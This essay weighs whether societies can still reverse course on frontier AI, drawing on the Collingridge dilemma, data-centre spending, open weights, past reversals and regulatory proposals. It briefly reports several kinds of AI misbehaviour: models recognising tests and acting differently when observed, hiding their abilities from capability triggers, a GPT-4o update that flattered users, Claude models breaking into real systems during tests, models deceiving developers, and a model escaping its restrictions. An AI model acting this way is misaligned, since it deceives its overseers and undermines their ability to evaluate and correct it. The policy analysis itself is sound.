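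The car industry has had a similar problem. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Researchers had become suspicious after measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Volkswagen did this deliberately, whereas an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

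The 96% figure doesn't show that suspicion changed Mythos 5.2's behavior. A model that suspected a test just as often during ordinary work might behave the same way in both settings. Researchers need to know how the two settings differ, and they can measure that only by also watching models in real use. The AI Security Institute warns that this is getting harder too, because several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

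Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that harm often emerges from the way models, companies, users and regulations affect one another, rather than from a single model. Suppose employers use AI to sort job applications and applicants use AI to write them. Each tool could pass its own safety test while the two together made hiring less fair. A government could therefore know a great deal about each model and still not foresee such harms. Paz concludes that regulators can't list them in advance and should use simulations and keep revising their rules. The argument is mostly theoretical and doesn't show how much of AI's harm arises this way.

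### The evidence dilemma

AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks takes time to collect and assess. Bengio and colleagues call the problem this creates for policymakers the *evidence dilemma*. Governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work or even do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed to serious harm.

The evidence dilemma is close to the Collingridge dilemma, but waiting is risky for a different reason. Collingridge worried that a technology would become entrenched, whereas the evidence dilemma would remain even if everyone could stop using AI tomorrow without difficulty or expense, because people could still be harmed before the evidence arrived. Acting early also carries a risk of entrenchment, because a bad rule can become hard to change.

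In Collingridge's account, people eventually learn a technology's effects, even if too late. With frontier AI, they might learn the effects of one generation of models only after another has replaced it. A government that waited for complete evidence could then wait indefinitely, because most of the good evidence would be about models no longer in use.

### Should policy wait for evidence?

Many people say that AI policy should be "evidence-based", but they disagree about what this requires. After vetoing the safety bill SB 1047 in September 2024, California's governor asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), argued that policymakers should not wait to observe harm and can also use evidence from simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial tests, in which researchers try to make a model misbehave.

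Because this evidence is still limited, Bommasani and colleagues recommend rules that would produce more of it. Companies would publish information about their models and how they tested them. The law would protect outside researchers who look for faults and employees who report dangers. A reporting system would collect cases of harm after release, so regulators could notice patterns no single victim would see. These rules suit Collingridge's approach because a government can usually repeal a reporting duty much more easily than it can close an industry.

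In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn that demands for evidence can become a way to avoid acting. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s used such demands to delay regulation. A high standard of proof also biases policy towards harms that are easy to measure, such as a chatbot's wrong answers, and away from catastrophes, which nobody can study in a trial.

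Casper and colleagues say the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people identify, study and debate risks, which is largely what Bommasani and colleagues want too. It is harder to say what a government should do if several years of reports still leave the danger uncertain. Asking for more reports would be easy, and an industry that feared stricter rules would have good reason to support that. Governments can guard against this kind of delay by deciding beforehand which findings would lead to which restrictions. But METR's doubts about Anthropic's early warning threshold suggest that people will still argue about whether those findings have been made.

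### Did people already know enough?

One could object that ignorance is mostly an excuse, because researchers described many of AI's harms before the products existed. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Miles Brundage and colleagues warned that AI would make it easier to write convincing, targeted fraudulent messages and to imitate people's voices. In 2021, a year before ChatGPT, Laura Weidinger and colleagues listed 21 risks of language models in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, including discrimination, false information, help with fraud and people trusting humanlike chatbots too much. Several of these harms are now well documented. On this view, governments lacked the will to act, as they did with leaded petrol after 1925.

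This is persuasive for fraud and fake intimate images. Police and regulators already understood both harms, and didn't need to forecast the abilities of future models to see that cheaper tools would lead to more victims. But it is easier to list 21 risks than to say which will be serious. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* cites G'sell (2024) as observing that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely. An early warning also gives little guidance if it doesn't identify what to change, and Parson noted that "AI" covers many different things.

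The objection is weakest for catastrophic risks from future models. People have described these dangers in advance too, but experts disagree widely about how likely they are, and METR's reviewers could not settle the question even for models that already existed. A government with the political will to act would still not know how strict to be.

Weidinger and colleagues warned about misplaced trust in 2021, when far fewer people used AI companion apps. Nobody could yet measure the effects of years of use, but a health agency could have started following a group of users and a similar group of non-users. By now it would have about five years of results.

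## Whether it is still cheap to change course on frontier AI

People may stay unsure about frontier AI's effects for a long time, so it matters how expensive it would be to change course later. Collingridge thought people could judge this without a forecast, by checking a technology's lead time, unit size, capital intensity and dependence on special infrastructure. The result for AI is mixed, because companies can replace a model in months but are committing money for decades to the data centers that run it.

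### Flexible models, inflexible buildings

OpenAI added GPT-4o to ChatGPT in May 2024 and retired it there 21 months later, in February 2026. Some companies now move much faster. Google released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, as Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026). An AI company can change a model that runs on its own computers for every user almost overnight, which a carmaker in 1908 could not have done with the engines already on the road.

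Data centres are much less flexible. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed about $3.2 trillion to future spending, by Bloomberg's count (Stanciuc, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*). Leases make up $1.3 trillion of this, and some run for 30 years. Alphabet's commitments have grown nearly eightfold in a year. The total includes some commitments that have little to do with AI, such as content deals at Alphabet and Amazon, and each company reports its figures differently.

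Much of the building is already under way. Big technology companies had spent more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure by July (Morales, 2026, *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*). US spending on data centre buildings, excluding the servers inside, rose 73% in a year to an annual pace of $85 billion (Downing, 2026, *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace*).

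A company that replaced its main model twice a year would run sixty models during a 30-year data center lease. It would normally owe the rent even if it ran none of them, so the lease makes changing course more expensive even before the building opens.

Leading models are also getting more expensive to train. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites a projection that training one will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if costs keep growing 2.4-fold a year.

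| Sign of inflexibility | Models | Data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Long lead time | Weak: a new version takes months | Strong: a large site and its power supply can take years |
| Large unit size | Growing: one training run may soon cost $1 billion | Mixed: sites are huge, but owners fill them with many identical machines |
| Capital intensity | Strong: developers pay for training before a model earns anything | Very strong: owners pay for land, buildings and chips first |
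| Special infrastructure | Strong: leading models need large data centres | Mixed: sites need power and cooling, which have other uses |

Data centres are easier to repurpose than Collingridge's reactors. A uranium enrichment plant has little other use, but the best AI chips suit almost any kind of model, and Leicht points out in *A Moving Target* (2025) that owners can easily divide up their chips and rent them out. The buildings therefore commit companies to using a great deal of computing power, but not to a particular kind of AI.

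The spending also looks like the start of a hedging circle, in which planners build for high demand and then find uses for what they have built. In July 2024 Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much, a view that electricity planners of the 1960s would have shared. It isn't yet clear whether AI companies will find uses for what they build, and Stanciuc mentions a warning from the research firm Gartner that much of the spending may never pay off.

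The concentrated supply of chips makes it easier to change course, because governments can act through a few companies. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. The United States has used this concentration since 2022 to restrict sales to China.

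Frontier AI may be harder to control than CFCs were, even though only a handful of companies develop leading models. DuPont could sell other refrigerants in place of CFCs. An AI company can likewise profit from replacing a risky model with a safer one, but it has nothing comparable to sell if a government wants less AI.

### Who already depends on AI

OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) that 1.2 billion people use its products every week. ChatGPT was then less than four years old. Cars took far longer to reach that many people, but the number of weekly users is weak evidence of how hard it would be for them to stop using the products.

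Surveys of use give a better idea of how hard it would be to change course. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts the share of people who use generative AI at 62% in May 2026. Nearly 90% of these users use it every week, but only a quarter, or about 15% of everyone surveyed, use it every day. Two surveys of use at work show a rise towards 50%, while another shows a fall. A company that has dismissed its translators would find it harder to stop using AI than someone who asks a chatbot for recipes and could go back to a search engine tomorrow.

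Investors depend on AI as well. The Bank of England warned in November 2026 that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one area more likely to spread. A government that wanted to restrict AI would therefore have to consider the effects on lenders as well as on AI developers. The debt could also cause a sudden, unplanned slowdown if profits disappoint and lenders stop lending.

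Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to become a political force. Employees of AI companies, service firms and infrastructure providers could join AI entrepreneurs in an "AI-loyalist" bloc that defends the industry. People who lose their jobs or independence to AI could form an opposing bloc. This prediction is speculative, but it resembles what happened with cars and coal. Jedlička notes that many of the workers at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to resist than the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811.

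Rivalry between countries makes restraint harder still. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, explains that satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what its owners are training there. Each country therefore has reason to doubt that a rival has really stopped. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has written that slowing down would probably be good if the world could coordinate it, but that without coordination the development of powerful technology continues. He may be sincere, but this is also the view of someone whose company is competing in the race.

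### Weights that nobody can recall

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training. OpenAI could retire GPT-4o because it kept the weights on computers it controlled. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, run the model, and remove many of its safeguards. The developer can publish a better version later, but can't delete the old one from other people's machines.

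Even a limited release of a model can become permanent. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights publicly online. Meta asked websites to take copies down but couldn't get them all back, just as nobody could collect CFCs from the air after a ban.

The comparison with CFCs is limited because model weights do nothing until someone runs them, whereas CFCs destroyed ozone on their own. The largest models need expensive machines, so a government could put pressure on the companies that rent those machines out. Old models also matter less for some purposes as defences improve. But an old model that could help someone make a biological weapon would stay dangerous even after better models came out.

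Open weights also make users less dependent on a single company, but they can leave society unable to correct a mistake. If OpenAI had published the weights of GPT-4o, people who loved the model could have kept it, and OpenAI could not then have withdrawn it from them for safety reasons.

The best open models trail the leading closed ones by some months. So when one company keeps a capable model closed, that may only delay open access to its abilities until another company releases a similar model. The few companies that have a new ability may be able to withdraw it only during those months.

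### What reversals have cost so far

People have already reversed some decisions about AI, and these cases give a rough idea of how hard it is to change course. The easiest reversal involved an update to GPT-4o. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025, and it made the model flatter its users and agree with bad ideas. Users complained, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later. Hardly anyone resisted the reversal.

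Withdrawing the whole model was harder. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested. Some had built work routines around the old model, and others described losing it as losing a friend. Within about a day OpenAI promised to bring it back for paying customers. In January 2026 it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT for good on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Some people protested again, but OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

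The 0.1% figure understates how many people wanted the model, because by then most users would have had to pay to use it. Still, the episode shows that a company can wear down resistance in six months by offering a replacement and keeping the old product available for a while. Jedlička expects this kind of attachment to matter more as AI becomes part of care and family life. OpenAI lost little money by retiring GPT-4o, and most of the harm fell on users who were grieving for it.

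At the end of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It objected that the company had no legal basis for collecting so much personal information and did not check users' ages. OpenAI then blocked access from Italy. Matteo Salvini, a deputy prime minister, called the order disproportionate. The service returned on 28 April, after OpenAI had added privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

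In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists Kreitmeir and Raschky measured some of the disruption from Italy's block on ChatGPT. They compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days after the block and then recovered. The recovery doesn't prove that Italians had learned to manage without ChatGPT, because they also made more use of tools that get around blocks, and Microsoft's Bing, which ran on an OpenAI model, was still available.

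These reversals were easy but small. OpenAI replaced one of its products with another, and Italy let ChatGPT back in after a month. No one in either case tried to make a society use less AI, or to remove an AI system from an institution that had reorganised itself around it.

A Dutch case comes closer to that, though it didn't involve frontier AI. SyRI was a government system that combined official records to flag people who might be committing fraud. In 2020 a court ruled that it violated human rights, and the government accepted the ruling and stopped using it. Officials could still investigate fraud in other ways, which probably made SyRI easier to give up.

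### The case that the window is closing

Bommasani and colleagues argued in June 2025 that California had a chance to shape AI early, but that "policy windows do not remain open indefinitely". They based this on the history of the internet. Its designers worked for a small, trusted community and built in little security. In the 1970s, researchers warned that security was weak. In 1988 a student, Robert Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It copied itself out of control and affected 5% to 10% of those machines within a day. Policymakers reacted to incidents one at a time, and by 2002, when the internet was commercial and had many owners, the flaws "had effectively become locked in".

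This is a good example of entrenchment, because people knew about the danger and still failed to act while change was still easy. The size of the loss is less certain. Bommasani and colleagues put the annual cost to the United States at "millions of dollars", but then put consumers' losses at 0.9% to 4.1% of GDP, which would be more than $250 billion a year.

Late improvement was also possible. In 2014 most web pages still travelled unencrypted. By 2020 browser makers, website owners and a free service that issued security certificates had encrypted the great majority by building on the old design rather than replacing it. The change came about twenty years later than it might have, and criminals profited in the meantime.

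Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that AI differs from the early internet in that developers can test a model in isolation and have more control over its release. This holds for closed models, but not once a model's weights are public. The case for urgency is therefore strongest for decisions about releasing weights and for standards that many other products will build on.

CFG agrees that the opportunity is "rapidly narrowing", but warns that the EU's AI Act may be premature and could lock institutions into the wrong approach, and expects the Act to be difficult to amend. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems by a year or more. Governments may therefore find it easier to loosen AI rules than CFG feared, though switching to a different approach may not be as easy.

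### The case that it is too early for comprehensive rules

Leicht, who writes about AI policy, is more worried about locking in the wrong rule. Early drafts of the AI Act focused on particular uses of AI. When general-purpose models became important, later drafts added rules for models that took a large amount of computing power to train. Developers then found that a model could do much better if it used more computing power while answering, which made the computing power used in training a poorer guide to its abilities. Leicht thinks California's SB 1047 would have had the same problem.

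Leicht doubts that anyone can find out in time which kind of AI is coming. Nobody can tell from a cluster of chips what its owner will run on it next year. Research breakthroughs sometimes become public only when a product appears. Effects on jobs or economic growth are easier to see, but a sudden advance could do harm before those effects show up in the statistics.

Leicht considers two ways to legislate anyway:

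- Governments can pass rules that suit any kind of AI, such as duties to report risks and protection for whistleblowers. Leicht supports these but thinks they fall far short of the problem.
- They can pass rules that take effect only when AI reaches a stated level of ability. Leicht thinks the tests are too crude for this. Developers could train a model to avoid the trigger, or the model could hide what it can do. Politicians also get little credit for a law that does nothing for years.

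The argument for holding back therefore applies only to comprehensive regulation. Leicht was glad when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, because governments might need to act quickly.

Leicht is right that a law can aim at the wrong thing, as Congress did with digital tape, and METR's disagreement with Anthropic over whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold supports the doubts about triggers. The argument's weakness is that if AI keeps changing as fast as it has, every year will be too early to make rules. Leicht partly concedes this, saying that people may be sure a kind of AI deserves attention only when it is too late. This is the Collingridge dilemma, and it is a much stronger reason for rules that governments can revise easily than for having no rules.

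### The case that slow adoption leaves time

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are less worried about timing. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing new methods, turning them into products, and getting people and firms to adopt those products, each of which has its own speed limits. In a World Bank talk of the same name, Narayanan illustrated the later stages with a language model that is turned into a code editor. Individuals use the editor to create simple apps, and eventually people adapt their lives to software made for one person.

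The need for real-world testing often slows AI development. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra describes this idea using the example of AI that drives cars or books travel. Its developers need to learn from failures in real conditions, but those failures take time to collect, and many people don't want to be test subjects.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor restate their view that people experience AI's benefits and risks when someone deploys it, so governments and institutions have many chances to intervene between a laboratory breakthrough and its effects on society. They think this holds even if AI starts to improve itself. They admit that nobody can foresee AI's effects on society. They note that the spread of AI companions, and some of the harm from chatbots that flatter their users, took most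 observers by surprise. In 2021, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo predicted the technology of the mid-2020s very accurately, but its social effects much less so. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to build resilience.

They also oppose strict laws based on superintelligence. According to a review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, they reason that preparations made today for such a distant danger would end up aimed at the wrong thing. They have no such objection to laws against present harms.

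Recent results cast some doubt on a side prediction by Narayanan and Kapoor, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events. AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, in September 2026, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. In a separate comparison, Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) found a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems. But Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is about adoption, and they say that no new model, good or bad, should change anyone's mind about it. The modest share of people who use AI every day is some evidence for that claim.

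Some harm can happen before AI is widely adopted. The Claude models that broke into real computer systems in 2026 did so during tests, and a criminal group needs only one copy of a capable model to cause harm. Slow adoption gives a society time to adjust to changes in work or schooling, but much less time to deal with an attack.

Institutions that are slow to adopt a technology also tend to be slow to give it up. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, partly because air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the harm from the delay. Their example is just as good a reason to expect that an agency that finally rebuilds its work around AI in 2035 will still be using the same system in 2070.

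### The case that it is already too late

Few writers say outright that the chance to redirect AI has gone, but the health researcher Maria Alejandra Pinero De Plaza comes close in *AI is already here* (Research Communities by Springer Nature, 2026). She argues that societies rarely negotiate the terms of a technology before it becomes part of everyday life, and that people who can complain about AI or choose between products still have little influence over its direction. She asks whether they can build enough collective power to redirect something they already use. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* makes a narrower claim, that it is "too late to fix" AI systems once institutions have built them into decisions about credit, welfare or policing.

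The argument that changing course is now hard would be stronger if it combined several facts. More than a billion people use AI, and five companies owe trillions of dollars for what they need to provide it. Capable models are already on private computers around the world. The two governments best able to restrain the industry are competing with each other, and the people with the most power over AI gain the most from continuing. Each obstacle might be manageable alone, but anyone who wanted to change course would face them all at once.

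This is a serious argument about the will to act, but it is less convincing about how hard it would be to change course. Ending leaded petrol and coal power looked just as unlikely when millions of people relied on them, and both turned out to be feasible. Most dependence on AI is also recent. Programmers who lost ChatGPT in 2023 had worked without it five months earlier, and firms still employ plenty of people who remember how to do their jobs without AI, though they won't always.

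### Several windows instead of one

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different parts of AI. Bommasani and colleagues focus on standards and early design, Leicht on the technical methods that keep changing, and Narayanan and Kapoor mostly on workplaces. Changing course may still be easy in one of these areas and already hard in another.

The railways show how this can happen. Jedlička recalls that Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute between companies that had built their tracks to different widths. Railways have replaced their locomotives many times since then but kept the standard width, so an engineer who looked only at locomotives would have thought the railways were easier to change than they were.

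| What people might want to change | What makes it hard | Does a new model reopen the choice? |
|---|---|---|
| A closed model's behaviour | Attached users, reused data and methods | Largely |
| Published weights | Copies outside anyone's control | No |
| Data centres | Leases, debts and power connections | No, though they can run a different model |
| Daily habits | Lost skills and abandoned alternatives | A little, if the new model works differently |
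| Institutions | New staffing, software and rules | Rarely |

Even in the top row, a new model doesn't reopen every earlier choice. Jedlička uses the term "foundational imprints" for early choices that leave traces in later models, such as what data developers train on and whose instructions a model prioritizes. Training a new model partly on text from an old one may also carry over the old model's faults. The developer gets to choose again, but users and parliaments have a say only if the developer consults them or the law requires it.

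New models can also make it harder to change course in other ways. Each improvement gives hospitals and banks another reason to move work to AI, so more of what they do depends on it. Over ten years, a society could have twenty chances to change its models and still steadily lose the ability to do without them.

The several-windows view is the most plausible of the five, but it could become an excuse for waiting, because someone can always point to a part of AI that is still flexible. The view is useful only if we also identify which decisions will become hard to change soonest. On present evidence, these are decisions to publish the weights of very capable models, which nobody can undo, and to sign long contracts for data centres, which companies are doing now. Decisions about how institutions use AI come next. Most are still at an early stage, and they may matter more in the end.

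### What evidence would tell the positions apart

If the chance to change course on frontier AI is disappearing, the same reversal should get harder over time. Researchers could test this by repeating Kreitmeir and Raschky's study whenever an AI service fails for a day. Italian programmers recovered from the loss of ChatGPT within days in 2023. If programmers in 2027 need weeks, or can't finish their work at all, reversal has become harder. A short outage won't show how hard it would be to give AI up for good, but it would show whether the difficulty is rising or falling.

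Another thing to measure is whether people keep the skills they would need to work without AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to spot growths in the bowel. Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found at least one in 22.4%. The study was observational and the patients may have differed, so AI may not have caused the whole drop. But if the result holds up, AI became harder to give up within months of being adopted, although nobody had decided to depend on it. A hospital could check for this by switching its AI off for a day every few months and recording what its staff miss.

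Leicht's position can be tested by checking how well old rules still fit the technology. The AI Act, for example, singles out general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. If experts agreed in 2027 that a rule written in 2025 still covered the models they were most worried about, and few others, the technology would have settled enough for more ambitious laws. If legislators had to rewrite such rules every year, Leicht's caution would look wise.

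Narayanan and Kapoor's view would be hard to defend if large institutions reorganised themselves around AI within a year or two, or if a model that few people used did great damage. It would look stronger if daily use kept rising slowly while models improved quickly. Their guide describes a plan for an early warning system that tracks when AI agents become able to have large real-world effects. They also complain, fairly, that people can't agree on how fast AI is spreading now.

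The view that it is already too late to change course is the hardest to test, because it predicts that companies and governments will reverse a decision only when they lose little by doing so. Every reversal so far fits that prediction. If even one government took a profitable and popular AI product off the market and kept it off for several years, that would be good evidence against this view.

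## Proposals to keep decisions about AI reversible

Several proposals from 2026 would make mistakes about frontier AI easier to notice or undo. Many resemble Collingridge's advice without citing it. Winter and Bullock discuss the pacing problem in *Radical Optionality* but never mention Collingridge. Neither does the text of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from AI company employees who want society to have an "option to buy time". Scholars are more likely to name the dilemma, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* do.

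### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and use the time to become good at regulating. They start from four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI, which would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what good or harm will follow, or how best to govern it.
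3. Because it will have military uses, governments will have to oversee it to some degree.
4. Building the institutions to do this takes years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

The second assumption is close to Collingridge's information problem. The fourth extends his worry about lead times to the government, since a competent regulator, like a reactor, takes years to build.

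From these assumptions they derive a programme with several parts:

- Companies report sensitive information about their models to the government and publish the rest. Independent auditors later check whether the companies' safety plans are adequate and whether they follow them.
- The law protects employees who report a serious danger, even if nobody has broken a law.
- Governments set up secure ways to share information with each other and with companies.
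- Agencies define which models the rules cover, and some rules take effect only when a stated trigger occurs.
- Government testing bodies get more money, a wider mandate and better ways to hire experts.
- Governments set voluntary security standards to help companies protect model weights from theft.
- Congress leaves state AI laws alone until it has decided on a federal approach.

California's vetoed bill SB 1047 shows why some proposals would have agencies define which AI models a law covers. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency with authority over the threshold could have changed it fairly quickly, but the legislature would have had to pass a new bill.

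### Is preparation as cheap as it sounds?

Winter and Bullock say these measures would place "only negligible burdens" on AI companies, and that taxpayers would bear most of the cost. This is plausible for reporting requirements. They estimate that a federal rule proposed under President Biden, and later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The companies suggested changes but did not object to the basic idea. Audits would cost more, and badly drafted whistleblower protections could help employees leave with trade secrets, as Winter and Bullock acknowledge.

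Their argument about public spending is weaker. They think governments should spend almost without limit, because even a measure with only a 5% chance of helping would be worth its cost. Thousands of measures could pass that test, so it doesn't help a government choose among them. Governments are also short of AI experts, not just money. Winter and Bullock report that the US and the EU both struggle to hire them, partly because companies can pay many times as much.

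A more serious problem is that a government can get better at making decisions while the decisions get harder to carry out. Suppose it spends five years building an excellent regulator. In that time, hospitals reorganise their work around AI, companies sign more leases for data centres, and developers publish more model weights. The regulator will understand the technology much better than officials do now, but almost every remedy will be harder to apply. The option to change course later is then worth much less, just as an option to buy a house in 2031 is worth much less if it doesn't fix the price at today's level.

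Winter and Bullock warn that a government that starts late will probably miss its chance to act proportionately. Protecting weights from theft would prevent one kind of irreversible loss, but none of their measures limits how quickly institutions come to depend on AI or stops a developer from publishing weights. They also oppose a moratorium on building data centres. Collingridge would have wanted further measures, such as a requirement that public services keep a working alternative to AI.

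They also leave out broader emergency powers, because a government could abuse them. They cite a dispute in which the US Department of War appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish Anthropic over a contract negotiation. This is a good reason for restraint, but without broader powers, a well-informed government might discover a danger and still have no quick legal way to deal with it.

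### Monitoring through law

California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), New York's RAISE Act, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already require some of the reporting that Winter and Bullock want.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Large developers publish it | Large developers publish it | Developers write a more detailed plan and a report on each model, and send some of this to the EU's AI Office |
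| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Status at the end of 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | The code is voluntary, but the duties behind it have applied since August 2025, with enforcement due from August 2026 |

These laws require monitoring, which matters because a company that finds a fault in its own product has reasons to keep quiet. California's law also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This partly addresses a concern in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) that most regulation applies when a company releases a product, although companies often use their most capable models internally first.

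The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. California's definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, along with models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. The cases in which Claude broke into real computer systems during tests would probably not have qualified, because nobody was hurt and Claude had instructions describing a simulation. But a regulator trying to catch problems early would want to know about such near misses, just as aviation regulators learn a great deal from planes that almost collided.

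SB 53's protection for employees is also narrow. Winter and Bullock point out that it covers people who disclose catastrophic risks only if their job includes assessing or managing those risks. A programmer who discovered the same danger might have to rely on older laws that protect people who report a crime or other violation.

A federal law could still override the state laws. There is no national equivalent, since neither of the two US agencies that Mehta considers best placed to receive incident reports can require companies to submit them.

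### Acting on what monitoring finds

In *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of 72 works on technology and public institutions, Tran argues that to correct its decisions about AI, an institution must recognise and keep relevant knowledge, pass it on to other institutions, protect people who raise serious objections, give somebody the authority to make a correction, and preserve a workable alternative.

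Tran calls the link between evidence and authority *authoritative corrigibility*. Somebody must record the problem, and a responsible body must respond with reasons that others can review and be able to carry out its decision. *Retained option value* is how far an institution can still change course in practice after it has committed itself. Tran illustrates the difference with two imaginary hospitals. At one, a committee can suspend an AI system, but the hospital has no safe way to treat patients without it. At the other, switching to a different system would be easy, but nobody has a duty to consider complaints about the current one.

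California's law has a weakness like the second hospital's. The state's emergency services office receives the reports, and the attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a violation, but the law gives the office no power to withdraw a dangerous model. The EU's AI Office can require a developer to restrict or recall a model, but regulators might hesitate to use that power if hospitals had come to depend on the model, as the first hospital's committee would.

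Tran's account also suggests how to check a claim that an institution can leave a supplier. A termination clause or a list of other vendors is weak evidence. A trial in which staff moved the data to another system, or a funded plan for continuing without AI, is much stronger evidence. Keeping a system after a complaint can be a sound decision if the people responsible record their reasons and can revisit them.

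All this takes money and reduces efficiency somewhat. A hospital has to keep staff who can do the work without the system, and run tests that seem unnecessary while everything is going well. Tran selected the works in the review for their relevance and invented the hospitals. The five conditions are therefore a useful set of questions, but nobody has yet shown that institutions that meet them correct more of their mistakes.

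Mehta wants to agree on responses before a problem occurs. The model is bank regulation, which before the 2008 financial crisis concentrated on individual banks and missed risks that were building up across the whole industry. AI companies would report dangerous abilities and security failures to a government clearing house, which would pass them to groups of experts with response plans ready. Safeguards would also tighten as a model's possible damage grew, which Mehta would estimate as:

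effective compute at risk = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the effective computing power used to train the model, *A* is how independently it acts, and *R* is how many systems and users it could affect. *A* and *R* are each on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the highest level in the industry. With invented values of 0.8 for *A* and 0.5 for *R*, a model scores 0.4*C*. If the company cuts *R* to 0.05, the score falls to 0.04*C*. A company could therefore avoid some of the stricter safeguards by limiting how many people and systems depend on a model, which would also make the model easier to withdraw.

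Nobody has tested whether multiplying the formula's three numbers predicts damage, and Mehta proposes a voluntary pilot first. A model with little reach could do serious harm if it escaped its restrictions, so Mehta would set a minimum value of *R* for very capable models.

### Asking for a brake

Other proposals would slow AI development. In June 2026 Anthropic said AI companies should prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*. *Recursive self-improvement* means using AI models to build better ones, which can then build better ones still.

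*Pacing the Frontier* followed in July and eventually gathered 1,171 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", because no company or country wants to slow down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

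The letter's request is modest and, by Collingridge's standards, sensible. People can build a brake before they agree on whether to use it, and little is wasted if they never need it. The letter leaves open who would operate the brake and what would persuade them to use it. Those questions are harder, because the companies whose employees signed the letter were still competing with each other in December.

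### A wait before each new model helps build the next

Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on safety can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace development more generally.

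The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend. During this period, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the abilities of later ones. This would give people time to find the new model's faults before it wrote code or prepared data for its successor, which would make those faults harder to remove.

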